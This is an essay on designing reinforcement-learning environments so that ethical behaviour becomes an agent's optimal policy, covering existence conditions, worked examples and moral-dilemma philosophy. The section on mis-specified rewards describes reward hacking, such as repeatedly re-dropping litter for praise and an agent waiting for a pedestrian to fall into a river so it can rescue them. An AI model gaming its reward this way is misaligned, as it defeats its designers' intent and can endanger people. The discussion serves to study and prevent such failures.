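# When an environment can make ethical behaviour an agent's best policy, and what impossibility results show about machine ethics

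## What it means to make ethical behaviour the best policy

Machine ethics is the research field that aims to make machines behave according to ethical principles or reason with them. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) say the field has expanded rapidly since a 2006 workshop, with a more recent trend towards reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Such a program can behave well without reasoning about ethics. If it carries litter to a bin only because doing so brings the most reward, it will pass any test based only on its conduct, though it has weighed no moral considerations. Whether that would satisfy the field's aims is a separate question.

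If reward steers what a program does, a designer can try to make ethical behaviour earn the most reward. This provably works under some conditions and provably cannot work under others. Researchers call a proof that it cannot work an impossibility result, meaning a proof that no object of a stated kind can meet all the conditions on a stated list.

Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, examines the question with a small game about litter. Two agents (an agent is whatever does the choosing and learning) move along a narrow path towards separate destinations, and a piece of litter blocks one of them. The blocked agent can throw the litter out of its way at once and risk hitting the other agent, wait for the other agent to pass and then push the litter gently aside, or carry it to the nearest bin. Its reward is larger the sooner it arrives, and injuring the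 other agent does not reduce that reward. By the value of civility, throwing the litter is bad, pushing it aside is neutral and taking it to the bin is good, but the detour to the bin delays the agent and so lowers its reward.

Rodríguez Soto claims that this toy game contains all the problems a learning agent faces in ethical decision-making. That seems too strong, since the game has only one moral value and nobody doubts what the civil thing to do is. But it does have the conflict that matters for now, between what earns the agent the most reward and what is right.

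### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. In the litter game, it lists the positions of each agent and the litter. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as stepping forward or pushing the litter to the left. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. For example, in one version of the game the bystander sometimes stands still at the start and sometimes walks on, so the same push may hit or miss. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state.

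Together these make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of an environment. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. If the agent's history matters ethically (for example, whether it dropped the litter itself), the designer has to include that history in the state, or no reward can depend on it.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes, or with what probability, in each state. The value of a policy π from a state s is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows π from there on:

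V_π(s) = E[ R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + … | π, S_t = s ]

Here E is the expected value, S_t is the state at time t, and R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the next action. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later is worth 8.1. The discount factor matters for ethical behaviour because the reward for using the bin comes only at the end of a detour, and a low γ shrinks it.

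An *optimal policy* is one whose value, from every state, is at least as high as that of every other policy. "Best" is used only in this sense here, so an agent's "best interest" means the behaviour with the highest expected total reward, not its welfare or wishes.

The litter game has had one reward function so far, but it involves two concerns, the agent's individual objective and ethics. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodríguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2021) gives each concern its own rewards. It uses a *multi-objective Markov decision process*, which has the same states, actions and transitions as before but a list of rewards in place of one. R0 rewards the individual objective, which is what the agent was built to pursue apart from ethics. RN penalises breaking moral norms, and RE rewards praiseworthy acts. Each policy then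 has three values, V0, VN and VE, and the best policy on one may not be the best on another. Throwing the litter scores higher on V0, while using the bin scores higher on VN and VE. To get back to one ranking, the designer multiplies the ethical rewards by a weight and adds them to R0. The designer can calculate how large the weight must be.

An *ethical policy* does as well as possible on both the norm penalties and the praise rewards. An *ethical-optimal policy* serves the individual objective best among all ethical policies. In the litter game, an agent following such a policy takes the litter to the bin and then takes the quickest route to its destination. The goal is an *ethical environment*, in which every optimal policy is ethical-optimal.

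The word "every" is needed because options can tie. If throwing and binning earned the same total, both would be optimal, and the designer could not predict which one the agent would choose. Zhang, Chen and Parkes handled the same difficulty in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (2009) by assuming that an indifferent agent picks whichever option is worst for the designer.

### Changing the agent or changing its environment

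Most work in reinforcement learning takes the environment as given and looks for a better learner. Rodríguez Soto calls this the agent-centric approach and raises three objections to using it for ethics. First, an agent that receives several separate rewards needs a more complicated learning algorithm. Second, designers cannot assume that the agent will take the ethical rewards into account. Third, whoever wants the ethical behaviour has to control how the agent learns, so the approach does not help with agents built by somebody else. The alternative is to leave the agent unchanged and combine all the rewards into one, so that an ordinary learner behaves ethically by pursuing its usual goal.

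The objection about other people's agents also applies to changing the environment. Formally, the reward function is part of the environment, so adding an ethical reward counts as changing the environment. In practice, training software often computes the reward, and a designer who can change that computation already has considerable control over the agent. For a finished robot from another company, the added reward would have to be something the robot's objective already responds to, as a trading program's objective responds to a fee.

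In this literature, changing the environment mostly means adding rewards, which leaves the physical situation unchanged. Vishwanath and colleagues sorted the papers in their review, all from before January 2024, by the component each one modifies. Their table lists 22 papers under the reward function, 8 under the policy, and only one that changes the set of actions.

A designer can also change the situation itself. In the litter game, the designer might move the bin next to the path, put a barrier between the two agents, or remove the throwing action. Zhang and colleagues define environment design as an interested party making limited changes to the surroundings of an agent whose way of deciding is fixed, which covers all of these cases. Their examples include placing obstacles or changing the lighting to alter a robot's plans, and rearranging a website so that visitors contribute more. The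 framework also includes a set of admissible changes, since a real designer can make some changes and not others.

Changing the situation can succeed where some rewards fail. In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) left a learner's rewards alone and changed the effects of its moves. On a two-by-two grid, they wanted the learner to take the long way round to an adjacent target cell. If the designer can attach rewards only to cells, the rewards must rise along the route, or the learner will stop partway. But then the target has a higher reward than the first cell of the detour, so the learner steps straight into the target. Changing the effects of its moves got it to take the long way. However, a designer who can reward the moves themselves does not have this problem, and the ethical rewards in the litter game do attach to actions.

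Such changes take effort. On a larger grid with hills, where climbing often fails, Rabinovich and colleagues altered the dynamics so that the learner kept to the edges, much as if they had dug a hole in the middle. By their own measure, this took more than three times as much effort as speeding the learner along the route it would have taken anyway.

Rodríguez Soto traces the approach to mechanism design, the branch of economics that takes people's preferences as fixed and arranges incentives so that self-interested choices produce a socially desired outcome. The two are close, but Zhang and colleagues point out that mechanism design is mainly about getting people to reveal private information so that a central body can decide well, whereas in environment design the agents themselves act and the designer learns about them by watching. Environment design under that name goes back to Zhang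 and Parkes, in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* and related work, where typical cases are a teacher promoting study habits and a retailer who wants customers to write reviews. Researchers in automated planning still use the concept, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* extends it to any goal the designer might have.

The other root Rodríguez Soto names is the study of social dilemmas, situations in which everyone does worse because each person pursues only their own interest. Kollock's *Social Dilemmas* (1998) divides the remedies into three kinds. Motivational solutions assume that people give some weight to what happens to others. Strategic solutions assume that people are egoists and leave the situation as it is. Structural solutions change the rules of the game, for example by introducing a fine for littering.

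The litter game is an unusual social dilemma, though, because in Rodríguez Soto's payoff table for the version with two learning agents, both agents earn slightly more individual reward when both misbehave than when both use the bin. Their own objectives therefore give them no reason to prefer mutual good conduct, so the added rewards have to supply one.

### Available, best and learned

The claim that ethical behaviour is "achievable" for a machine can mean that an ethical policy is available in the environment, that it is the agent's best policy, or that the agent will learn it. Either of the first two can be true when the one after it is false.

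An environment may have no ethical policy available. Rodríguez Soto gives the simplest possible case, a game with one state and one action, where that action breaks a norm. Adding rewards cannot help, because rewards only change how existing policies rank. Adding a new action, or a new object such as a bin, might help. The assumption that at least one ethical policy is available is the *existence condition*, which *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* links to the philosophers' maxim that ought implies can.

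An ethical policy can also be available without being best. In the litter game, the agent can always reach the bin. Rodríguez Soto and two co-authors trained pairs of agents in the game with Q-learning and no ethical rewards. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of the long-term reward from each action in each state, and updates it after every step. After training, the litter ended up in a bin in 13% of test episodes, and somebody got hurt in 63%. The 13% looks like luck, because the litter landed just as often on some other spot out of the way. An agent can sometimes behave well when doing so isn't its best policy, but a designer cannot rely on it.

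Finally, an agent may fail to learn an ethical policy even when that policy is best. Suppose the designer does add a large reward for using the bin. If the agent throws the litter aside on its first few attempts, finds that this works, and stops experimenting, it will never discover the reward. Rabinovich and colleagues give the example of a child learning to ride a bicycle. Promising sweets or a trip to the park will make the child try harder, but it won't make riding any easier to learn. Safety wheels will, because they give a child who already has enough incentive a way to get from falling off to riding.

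An agent does not necessarily learn its best policy, but the literature sometimes treats "best" and "learned" as the same. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* claims in its abstract a formal guarantee that an agent *learns* to behave ethically. Its theorem is about optimal policies, and shows that if the existence condition holds, some weight makes every one of them ethical-optimal. The abstract's claim also requires a learner that reaches an optimal policy. In the thesis, Rodríguez Soto restricts the guarantees to tabular methods like Q-learning, some of which provably find an optimal policy under the right conditions. Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, has no such proof, and Rodríguez Soto concedes that nobody knows whether these agents have learned the ethical behaviour until somebody tests for it.

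## Defining ethical behaviour and testing whether any policy achieves it

Testing whether an agent behaves ethically, or could, requires a definition of ethical behaviour that a computer can check. Rodríguez Soto bases one on moral values such as civility and respect. Older moral theories sorted actions into obligatory, forbidden and permitted. In the twentieth century, philosophers including Chisholm and Urmson argued for another category, *supererogatory* actions, which are good but not required, such as giving to charity. A list of rules does not represent these actions well, because a rule that required giving would make it a duty, and without a rule giving would seem morally neutral. Rodríguez Soto therefore describes each moral value by both its norms and how good or bad each action is.

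### From a moral value to two rewards

Formally, a moral value v is a pair ⟨N_v, E_v⟩. N_v is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges one action. E_v scores actions between −1 (strongly against the value) and 1 (strongly in favour of it). For civility in the litter game, N_v contains one norm, which prohibits hitting the other agent with the litter. E_v gives 1 to putting the litter in the bin and −1 to hitting somebody. Throwing the litter aside when nobody is in the way breaks no norm.

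A consistency rule connects the two parts by requiring prohibited actions to score below zero and obligatory actions to score zero or more. This stops a designer from praising an action that the norms forbid. A score of zero suits duties like paying for what one takes from a shop, which everybody must do and nobody gets credit for. Rodríguez Soto also assumes that no two norms in N_v contradict each other, which excludes moral dilemmas.

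The designer then turns each part into a reward:

R_N(s, a) = −(the number of norms in N_v that action a breaks in state s)

R_E(s, a) = E_v(a) if that score is positive, and 0 otherwise

An agent breaks a norm by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory. Whether an action breaks a norm can depend on the state: throwing litter into the square on the left is harmless if the square is empty but prohibited if someone is standing there. The designer therefore has to specify which combinations of state and action break a norm, and in which states a good action earns praise.

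Every breach carries the same penalty of 1, so the reward doesn't distinguish hitting a person from breaking the most trivial rule on the list. R_E also sets negative scores to 0, so an action that is bad but permitted earns the same as a neutral one. Rodríguez Soto does this to avoid restricting the agent any further. But without the bin, no ethical reward would favour pushing the litter gently aside over flinging it across an empty street.

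*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* keeps the two rewards separate so that an agent cannot make up for breaking norms by performing many praiseworthy acts.

A case study in the thesis, written with Roselló-Marín and others, applies the translation to a system closer to a product, a conversational agent that asks survey questions while a person plays the video game Pong. At each step the agent can ask or wait, and its individual reward R0 is 1 for each valid answer. The moral value is respect. R_N subtracts 2 if the agent asks while the player is engaged in the game, if the answer is slow or invalid, or if the agent misses a good moment to ask by waiting while the player is not engaged. R_E adds 1 for a quick, valid answer obtained without interrupting the game.

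Waiting doesn't seem disrespectful. The norm against it looks like part of the individual objective (collect lots of answers) misplaced on the ethical side. Nothing in the formal definition would catch this, because the consistency rule compares norms with scores, and the designer supplies both.

### What counts as an ethical policy

In words, an ethical policy obeys all the norms and, within that, acts as praiseworthily as possible. As a formula, the definition is:

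V_N^π(s) = max_ρ V_N^ρ(s) and V_E^π(s) = max_ρ V_E^ρ(s), for every state s

where ρ runs over all the policies in the environment.

The verbal definition of an ethical policy doesn't quite match the formula. R_N is never positive, so a policy that breaks no norm has V_N = 0, the highest possible value. Any policy that meets the verbal definition therefore also satisfies the formula. But if every policy in an environment breaks some norm, the least bad one is still optimal on V_N, so it can count as ethical by the formula. Rodríguez Soto's own example of an environment without an ethical policy, the game whose only action breaks a norm, has this problem. The game has only one policy, which is trivially the best on both counts, so that policy is ethical by the formula.

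The survey agent probably has the same problem. R_N penalises it for slow and invalid answers, which it cannot foresee with certainty, and for waiting when the player is free. If every question carries some risk of a bad answer, no policy has V_N = 0. The trained agent accumulated negative rewards, which the study attributes to how demanding R_N is. That agent isn't ethical in the everyday sense of the definition, but it may well be ethical by the formula.

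There is still good reason to prefer the formula. Both versions have to hold from every state, including states that a well-behaved agent would never reach. If a robot starts an episode inside a room it may not enter, and each step it spends there is another breach, no policy has V_N = 0 from that state. On the strict reading, that one state means the whole environment has no ethical policy, even for a robot that starts outside and stays outside. Under the formula, a robot that starts inside can still act ethically by leaving as fast as it can.

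But "least bad" here means the smallest discounted sum of equal penalties. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a breach now adds 1 to the sum, a breach ten steps from now adds 0.35, and another one step later adds 0.31. The agent therefore prefers the two late breaches, which total 0.66, to one immediate breach. An agent that cannot avoid doing wrong will put it off, and may commit more breaches in order to do so. This problem disappears when V_N = 0 is attainable, because a policy with no breaches has a sum of zero whatever the discount factor and the size of the penalties.

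A designer can get most of the benefit of both readings by using the formula and also checking whether the best attainable V_N is 0 from the states where the agent actually starts. If it isn't, the agent's best policy breaks norms even though it is guaranteed to be "ethical", and anyone relying on the guarantee should know that.

### The existence condition and how to test it

Even under the formula, there may be no ethical policy, because the policies that score best on norms may not be the ones that score best on praise. Rodríguez Soto rules this out with the existence condition, one of two assumptions behind the thesis's main theorem. The other is that the environment has finitely many states and actions. Neither the theorem nor its proof gives any reason to think the existence condition holds in a particular environment.

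The design algorithm doesn't check whether an ethical policy exists either. It finds the policies that are best for some weighting of ethical against individual reward, picks the one with the highest V_N + V_E, and calculates a weight that makes this policy the agent's best. Some policy always has the highest sum, so the algorithm returns a weight, with no warning, even when the environment has no ethical policy.

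Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, compared this method with an agent that follows explicit moral reasons. Her summary of the method defines an ethical-optimal policy as one that maximises the combined return V_N + V_E. A finite environment always has such a policy, so her definition doesn't need the existence condition. Her definition and the method's own pick out the same ethical behaviour whenever that condition holds, which is probably why the difference is easy to miss.

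For a finite environment with γ below 1, a designer can test the condition by solving three ordinary problems with one reward each. Write V_N\*(s) for the highest value the agent can reach from state s if it collects only R_N, V_E\*(s) for the highest value if it collects only R_E, and V_{N+E}\*(s) for the highest value if it collects R_N + R_E. An ethical policy exists exactly when

V_{N+E}\*(s) = V_N\*(s) + V_E\*(s), for every state s

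The proof takes two lines:

1. If an ethical policy exists, it reaches V_N\* and V_E\* together, so its sum is V_N\* + V_E\*, and no policy can have a higher sum than that.
2. If the equation holds, take a policy that is optimal for R_N + R_E. Neither its V_N nor its V_E can exceed the maximum, yet together they add up to both maxima, so each must be at its maximum.

Rodríguez Soto uses much the same argument to prove that, given the existence condition, every policy optimal for the summed ethical reward is an ethical policy. The converse also holds, so the designer can check the existence condition instead of assuming it.

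In the litter game, the starting state passes the test. The agent never has to hit anybody, so the best V_N is 0. The best V_E is 0.24, which is the reward of 1 for using the bin, discounted over four steps at the thesis's discount factor (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The policy that always bins the litter reaches both values, so its total is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A full test would repeat this for the other states.

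The test needs the transition function. If the designer has only estimates from watching the agent, estimation error could hide a small gap between the two sides of the equation. A gap much larger than the error is still good evidence that no ethical policy exists. The size of the gap is also the least that any policy must give up, in norms and praise together, starting from that state.

### A boat and two rescues

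Suppose an agent stands on a riverbank beside somebody else's boat, and a person is in trouble downstream. Taking the boat without permission breaks a norm and carries a penalty of 1. The agent needs the boat to rescue anyone, and each rescue earns 1 in praise. The first rescue comes one step after taking the boat, and the rescue of a second person, if there is one, comes one step later. The discount factor is 0.9.

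| From the riverbank | One person to rescue | Two people to rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Best V_N (stay) | 0 | 0 |
| Best V_E (take the boat) | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 |
| Sum of the two | 0.9 | 1.71 |
| V_N + V_E if the agent stays | 0 | 0 |
| V_N + V_E if it takes the boat | −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 | −1 + 1.71 = 0.71 |
| Best V_N + V_E | 0 | 0.71 |

Both columns fail the test, since 0 is less than 0.9 and 0.71 is less than 1.71. Staying is best on norms and taking the boat is best on praise, so no policy is best on both. Under the summed reward, the agent still stays on the bank if one person is in the water and takes the boat if there are two.

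Settings that the designer chose for other reasons determine that two rescues are worth an unauthorised boat trip and one isn't, without anyone having decided this. With one person, the total is γ − 1, which is negative for every discount factor γ below 1, so the agent never goes. With two, the total is positive only if γ is above about 0.62, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.6 would leave both people in the water. The discount factor therefore determines whether the agent breaks the norm, although Dargasz recommends a value close to 1 "for technical reasons" in her own delivery example, where it has no moral significance.

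The wording of the norms matters just as much. If the designer writes one norm against theft and another against using things without permission, and taking the boat breaks both, the penalties add up to 2. The total for two rescues then drops to −0.29, and the agent stays where it is because the two norms overlap.

Increasing the ethical weight doesn't help, because the weight multiplies both R_N and R_E and so doesn't change the balance between them. In the case with two people, the design algorithm would select the policy of taking the boat, treat it as ethical-optimal, and calculate how much reward would make the agent follow it.

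The consistency rule doesn't prevent any of this, because it applies to one action at a time. Here the prohibited action and the praiseworthy one are different, and the conflict arises because the agent has to do one in order to do the other. With obligations, the conflict can arise even within a single step. If the agent must answer an alarm but does something praiseworthy instead, it gains 1 and loses 1 for that one action, and the rule permits this.

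Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that combining several moral considerations into one number hides the trade-offs between them and makes the result depend on how each is scaled, since they usually have no common unit. The boat is an example. In some environments, though, this criticism doesn't apply to norms and praise. A policy that is best on both counts is also best for any positive weighting of the two. Conversely, a policy that is best for every positive weighting must be best on each count, which follows from shrinking the other weight towards zero. So an ethical policy exists exactly when some policy stays optimal however the designer scales norms against praise.

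The survey study claims that its agent will learn the same ethical-optimal policy whatever the scale of the ethical rewards, as long as praise is positive and blame negative. If the designer scales norms and praise separately, the claim is true when the existence condition holds but can be false when it doesn't, as the boat with the doubled penalty shows.

### Whether the maximum is too much to ask

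A very small detail can also make the existence condition fail. In Dargasz's simulation, an agent delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. It receives a penalty of 1 for pushing a pedestrian off the bridge and praise for pulling people out of the river. Dargasz is most interested in the state where somebody is drowning and a pedestrian is blocking the way. The person in the water can stay afloat long enough for the agent to wait one step until the bridge is clear. An agent she trained on a weighted sum of the rewards did wait. In 1,000 test episodes, somebody ended up in the water 874 times, and the agent rescued them every time without pushing anybody.

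That is surely the right thing to do, but it probably doesn't count as ethical by the formula. At her discount factor of 0.9, waiting one step loses a tenth of the rescue's value, so the policy that is best on praise seems to be the one that rushes. The network she trained on the rescue reward alone, as part of her other agent, did push people off the bridge when they were in its way. If the policy that is best on praise also pushes people, it differs from the policy that is best on norms, which waits, and no ethical policy exists. The method worked well here because the sum happened to strike a sensible balance, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

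Rodríguez Soto anticipates a complaint of this kind, asking why a policy that collects 95% of the possible ethical reward should not count as ethical. The reply in the thesis is that if some good actions are optional, the designer should leave them out of the moral value or out of the reward. Rodríguez Soto also concedes that a more relaxed definition would be worth studying. According to a note in one of the thesis's papers, the strict definition makes the guarantees provable, much as game theory assumes that players always maximise their own utility.

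The reply about optional actions removes the reason for having E_v. Rodríguez Soto introduced this separate score to represent acts that are good but not required. Under the formal definition, though, a policy that passes up any attainable praise is not ethical, so every act with a positive score becomes required. If the designer deletes the optional acts instead, the agent has no ethical incentive to do them.

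In the litter game, Rodríguez Soto calculates a "regimented" policy that never hits anybody and has a V_E of 0.12, exactly half the maximum. The other agent stands still at the start in half the episodes, so the regimented agent presumably uses the bin only when throwing the litter would be risky, and throws it aside otherwise. Under the definition, this agent is as unethical as one that throws litter at people, although most people would call it a bit lazy about litter.

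Accepting 95% of the reward wouldn't be a good fix on its own, because the size of the shortfall doesn't reflect how serious the failure is. The rule would accept an agent that could make twenty equally valuable rescues but skips one and lets someone drown, since it still collects about 95% of the reward. It would reject an agent that always bins the litter but does so one step later than it could have, since that agent collects only 70% at the litter game's discount factor of 0.7.

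The strict definition treats lateness just as severely. In another of Dargasz's simulations, a person is stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The agent can go straight to them or take a slightly longer route that lets it deliver its parcel on the way. Dargasz thinks the longer route is probably permissible, though not ethically optimal. The trained agent took the direct route, as the method is designed to ensure.

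A better threshold would treat norms and praise differently. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest choosing among policies that meet a minimum on each moral dimension, but they don't specify the minimums or test the idea. A percentage threshold makes no sense for norms, since the best value is often 0 and 95% of 0 is still 0. So the designer could require the best attainable V_N and accept any V_E of at least c times the best V_E, with c between 0 and 1.

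A designer can test whether such a policy exists. In each state, the designer removes every action that would put the agent below the best attainable V_N, then finds the highest V_E that the agent can reach with the remaining actions. If this is at least c × V_E\*(s) in every state, a good enough policy exists, and otherwise none does. Setting c to 1 restores the original definition, and setting it to 0 leaves only the norms.

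The threshold c separates minor conflicts from serious ones. On the bridge, an agent that waits one step keeps 90% of the rescue's value, so that state passes for any c up to 0.9. On the riverbank, removing the prohibited action leaves the agent with no praise, so the case fails for every c above 0, as it should. Anything the agent must not skip, such as rescuing a drowning person, must then be defined as an obligation, to which the allowance doesn't apply. In the boat example, that would turn a conflict between a norm and praise into a conflict between two norms. The designer would also need a reward that leads an agent to a good enough policy, which is harder than rewarding the maximum.

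### When the specification itself is wrong

The test shows whether norms and praise are compatible in an environment, but not whether they describe good behaviour. Suppose the designer of the litter game gives praise of 1 each time a piece of litter goes into the bin, and the agent can take the litter out and drop it again. Dropping takes one step and binning takes another. With γ = 0.9, an agent standing at the bin with the litter in its hand can earn 1 by binning it once, or 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26 by binning it and dropping it again for ever.

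| Specification | Best V_N | Best V_E | Best V_N + V_E | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for every binning, no norm against dropping | 0 | 5.26 | 5.26 | Passes |
| Praise for every binning, dropping prohibited | 0 | 5.26 | 1 | Fails |
| Praise only the first time each piece is binned, dropping prohibited | 0 | 1 | 1 | Passes |

Under the specification in the top row, an ethical policy exists, but that policy is to litter for ever, so the guarantee would ensure that the agent litters.

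The obvious repair is to prohibit dropping litter. The agent then stops after one piece, because each further round loses 0.9 and gains 0.81. But the test now fails, as it should, because the agent that litters most still gets the most praise. The good behaviour also depends on a margin of only 0.09. If one kick at the bin spills two pieces and counts as one breach, each round loses 0.9 and gains 0.81 + 0.73, so the agent litters again. Praising the agent only the first time each piece goes into the bin removes the cause, but requires the state to record which pieces have been in the bin before.

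Researchers call this behaviour *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the designer wrote the reward. Dargasz anticipated this problem in her river simulation. She decided against rewarding each rescue because the agent would probably learn to push people in so that it could pull them out. Instead, she rewarded the agent only when the last person was out of the water. The agent could still have exploited this reward by emptying the river, pushing somebody in and emptying it again, so she also ended the rescue training episodes once everybody was out.

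Her agent trained on the summed reward learned where one of the pedestrians tended to fall into the water, went there before delivering its parcel, and waited for the fall. This helps explain why somebody fell in during 874 of its test episodes but only 631 of the episodes with her reason-following agent, which often delivered the parcel and ended the episode before anybody fell. The waiting agent did better by number of rescues, but the summed reward gave credit for rescues and none for an episode in which nobody needed one.

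In the simulation where the person was stuck but not drowning, the trained agent also walked around the delivery point when Dargasz placed the agent right next to it. The episode ended on delivery, so the agent would have missed the praise for the rescue if it had delivered the parcel first. Dargasz attributes this behaviour to her training setup, since a real delivery robot could drop off the parcel and then go back for the person.

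## Deciding what to do when no policy meets every requirement

Suppose a robot works nights in a care home under two norms. It must stay beside any resident it is helping to walk, and it must answer every alarm within a minute. The robot has just started helping Ada back to bed, which takes three minutes, when an alarm sounds in Ben's room. It can stay with Ada or answer Ben's alarm in time, but not both. The best attainable V_N from this state is below 0, so every policy breaks a norm, and no added reward can change that.

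The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reserves the term "moral dilemma" for cases where an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and where neither requirement overrides the other. The last condition rules out Plato's example, in which someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend who then loses his mind. The borrower should keep the weapon, because people's safety matters more than returning property on time. In a harder case, from Sartre, a student in wartime France felt bound both to fight the Germans and to stay with his mother, who had little else to live for.

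Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, counts a case as a genuine dilemma only if whatever the agent does is wrong in a way that warrants blame or guilt. A penalty of −1 involves neither blame nor guilt. A designer can therefore write a dilemma into R_N without creating a logical problem, since the robot loses a point whatever it does. Logical problems arise when a person or program reasons about what the robot ought to do.

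### Whether dilemmas are contradictory

The best-known argument against dilemmas starts from five claims that cannot all be true:

1. The robot ought to stay with Ada.
2. The robot ought to go to Ben.
3. The robot cannot do both.
4. If an agent ought to do one thing and ought to do another, it ought to do both.
5. If an agent ought to do something, it can do it.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that the robot ought to do both. Claim 5 then implies that it can do both, which contradicts claim 3. Claim 4 is the *agglomeration principle*, and claim 5 is the maxim that ought implies can.

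The philosophers Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman keep both principles and deny that 1 and 2 can be true together. If Ada and Ben have equally strong claims, Zimmerman holds that the robot has a single duty, to help one or the other. People often reason this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can save only one of two drowning people, and few would accuse her of doing wrong whichever one she saves. This answer is less convincing when every option is forbidden, as in the novel *Sophie's Choice*, where a guard makes a mother choose which of her two children he will kill.

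Bernard Williams accepts dilemmas and gives up agglomeration. On his view, the robot ought to stay and ought to go, but has no duty to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, thinks Williams goes too far in rejecting agglomeration entirely. If the robot ought to bring Ada her tablets and ought to bring her water, surely it ought to bring both. Beirlaen would therefore let duties combine as long as ought still implies can. E. J. Lemmon instead rejected the principle that ought implies can. Bohse (2005), in *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas*, keeps the dilemmas and both principles, but uses a logic in which a contradiction does not make every other statement provable.

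Giving up agglomeration or "ought implies can" isn't enough to defend dilemmas, because a second argument against them uses neither. Its premises are that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, and that if an agent ought to do something, it ought to do whatever that necessarily involves. Going to Ben necessarily involves leaving Ada, so leaving Ada is both obligatory and forbidden, which the first premise rules out. Defenders of dilemmas commonly reject the second premise, and there is some independent reason to. Treating an injured person necessarily involves someone being injured, but nobody ought to bring that about.

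The maxim "ought implies can" also motivates the existence condition, but it doesn't make that condition true. If the robot cannot obey both norms, the maxim implies at most that the robot has no duty to obey both. The designer then has to revise the norms or the building.

The two definitions of an ethical policy also fit different sides of this debate. The robot has no ethical option under the verbal definition once the alarm sounds, but staying and going can both be ethical under the formula if they score equally. The formula's result is a numerical version of Zimmerman's answer.

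### Marcus and the duty to redesign

Ruth Barcan Marcus defended dilemmas by rejecting the idea that a moral code which produces them must be inconsistent, without first picking a premise to attack. Greenspan (1983) describes her example of a doctor who can save only one of two patients who need him equally. Marcus holds that the code really does require him to save each of them, and that he isn't merely unsure which patient comes first.

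She defines a set of rules as consistent if people could obey all of them in all circumstances in some possible world. The doctor's rules conflict only because patients sometimes arrive two at a time. In a world where they never did, he could save everyone, so the rules are consistent by her definition.

Applied to machines, her definition makes norms consistent if there is *some* environment in which the best V_N is 0 from every state. The existence test from the previous section examines only one environment, so a designer who finds that every policy breaks a norm hasn't, by that result alone, shown that the norms are inconsistent. The robot might be able to obey all of them in a different building.

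McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, objects that this doesn't help somebody in a dilemma. Lawyers must keep their clients' secrets and must also tell the court when a client lies under oath. They could obey both rules in a world where clients never lied, but a lawyer whose client has just lied still can't obey both.

The objection works against the lawyer's use of the definition but less well against a designer's, because the designer may be able to build the other world. In Greenspan's account, Marcus drew a similar practical conclusion. Her second-order principle, a rule about how to live with the other rules, is that agents should avoid situations of conflict. For people who run institutions, this means arranging them so that conflicts arise less often. If Marcus is right, a care home that keeps putting its robot in this position has failed in its own duty to redesign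 the environment, even if the robot does as well as possible each time.

But her definition is too broad to guide the redesign. "Answer every alarm" and "answer no alarm" count as consistent, because anyone can obey both in a world without alarms. McConnell notes, in discussing conflicts between people, that a moral theory could avoid conflict by requiring only that everyone remain silent and celibate. A designer needs to know whether any change that is actually possible, and that leaves the robot a job worth doing, brings the best V_N to 0. Zhang and colleagues' set of admissible changes covers what is possible, but the designer has to add the requirement that the job still be worth doing.

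Marcus also thought that breaking one requirement to keep another leaves a residue, such as warranted guilt. In a passage on abortion quoted in the blog post *Ruth Barcan Marcus* (2012), she writes that insisting on a "solution without residue" in every case is "false to the moral facts". Her opponents reply that regret would be just as fitting as guilt. An army medic who amputates a leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes, though she has done nothing wrong. This dispute seems hard to settle by looking at feelings, especially for a robot that may have none. But both sides can agree that the care home owes Ben an explanation.

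### Russell's argument for setting dilemmas aside

Rodríguez Soto and co-authors assume that norms never contradict each other, and they defend this assumption with an argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. On this view, a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so even a machine that decides wrongly cannot cause more harm than a human would, and designers can disregard such cases.

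The assumption doesn't rule out conflicts in practice. The care home's two norms are consistent as written, but they conflict because the walk to Ada's bed takes three minutes. A designer who read the list of norms would find nothing wrong with it. A single norm can also conflict with itself, if Ben and another resident ring at the same moment from opposite ends of the building. Calculating the best V_N reveals these conflicts because the calculation takes the layout and the timing into account.

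Russell is right that when the reasons for two options really are balanced, a person could not have chosen better than a machine that takes either one. But balanced options can still cause different amounts of harm. If a nurse must decide whether to break a patient's confidence to protect a relative from danger, the wrong of breaking it might balance the greater physical risk of keeping it. Suppose a conflict like this comes up 1,000 times, and one option injures somebody in 10% of cases and the other in 2%. People who split evenly between the options cause 50 + 10 = 60 injuries. A machine that always takes the riskier option causes 100, even though there was a good argument for each choice.

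The comparison also assumes that the machine takes one of the options supported by good reasons. In *Sophie's Choice*, the guard will kill both children if the mother refuses to choose. A badly trained robot might leave Ada for Ben, turn back halfway, and fail them both.

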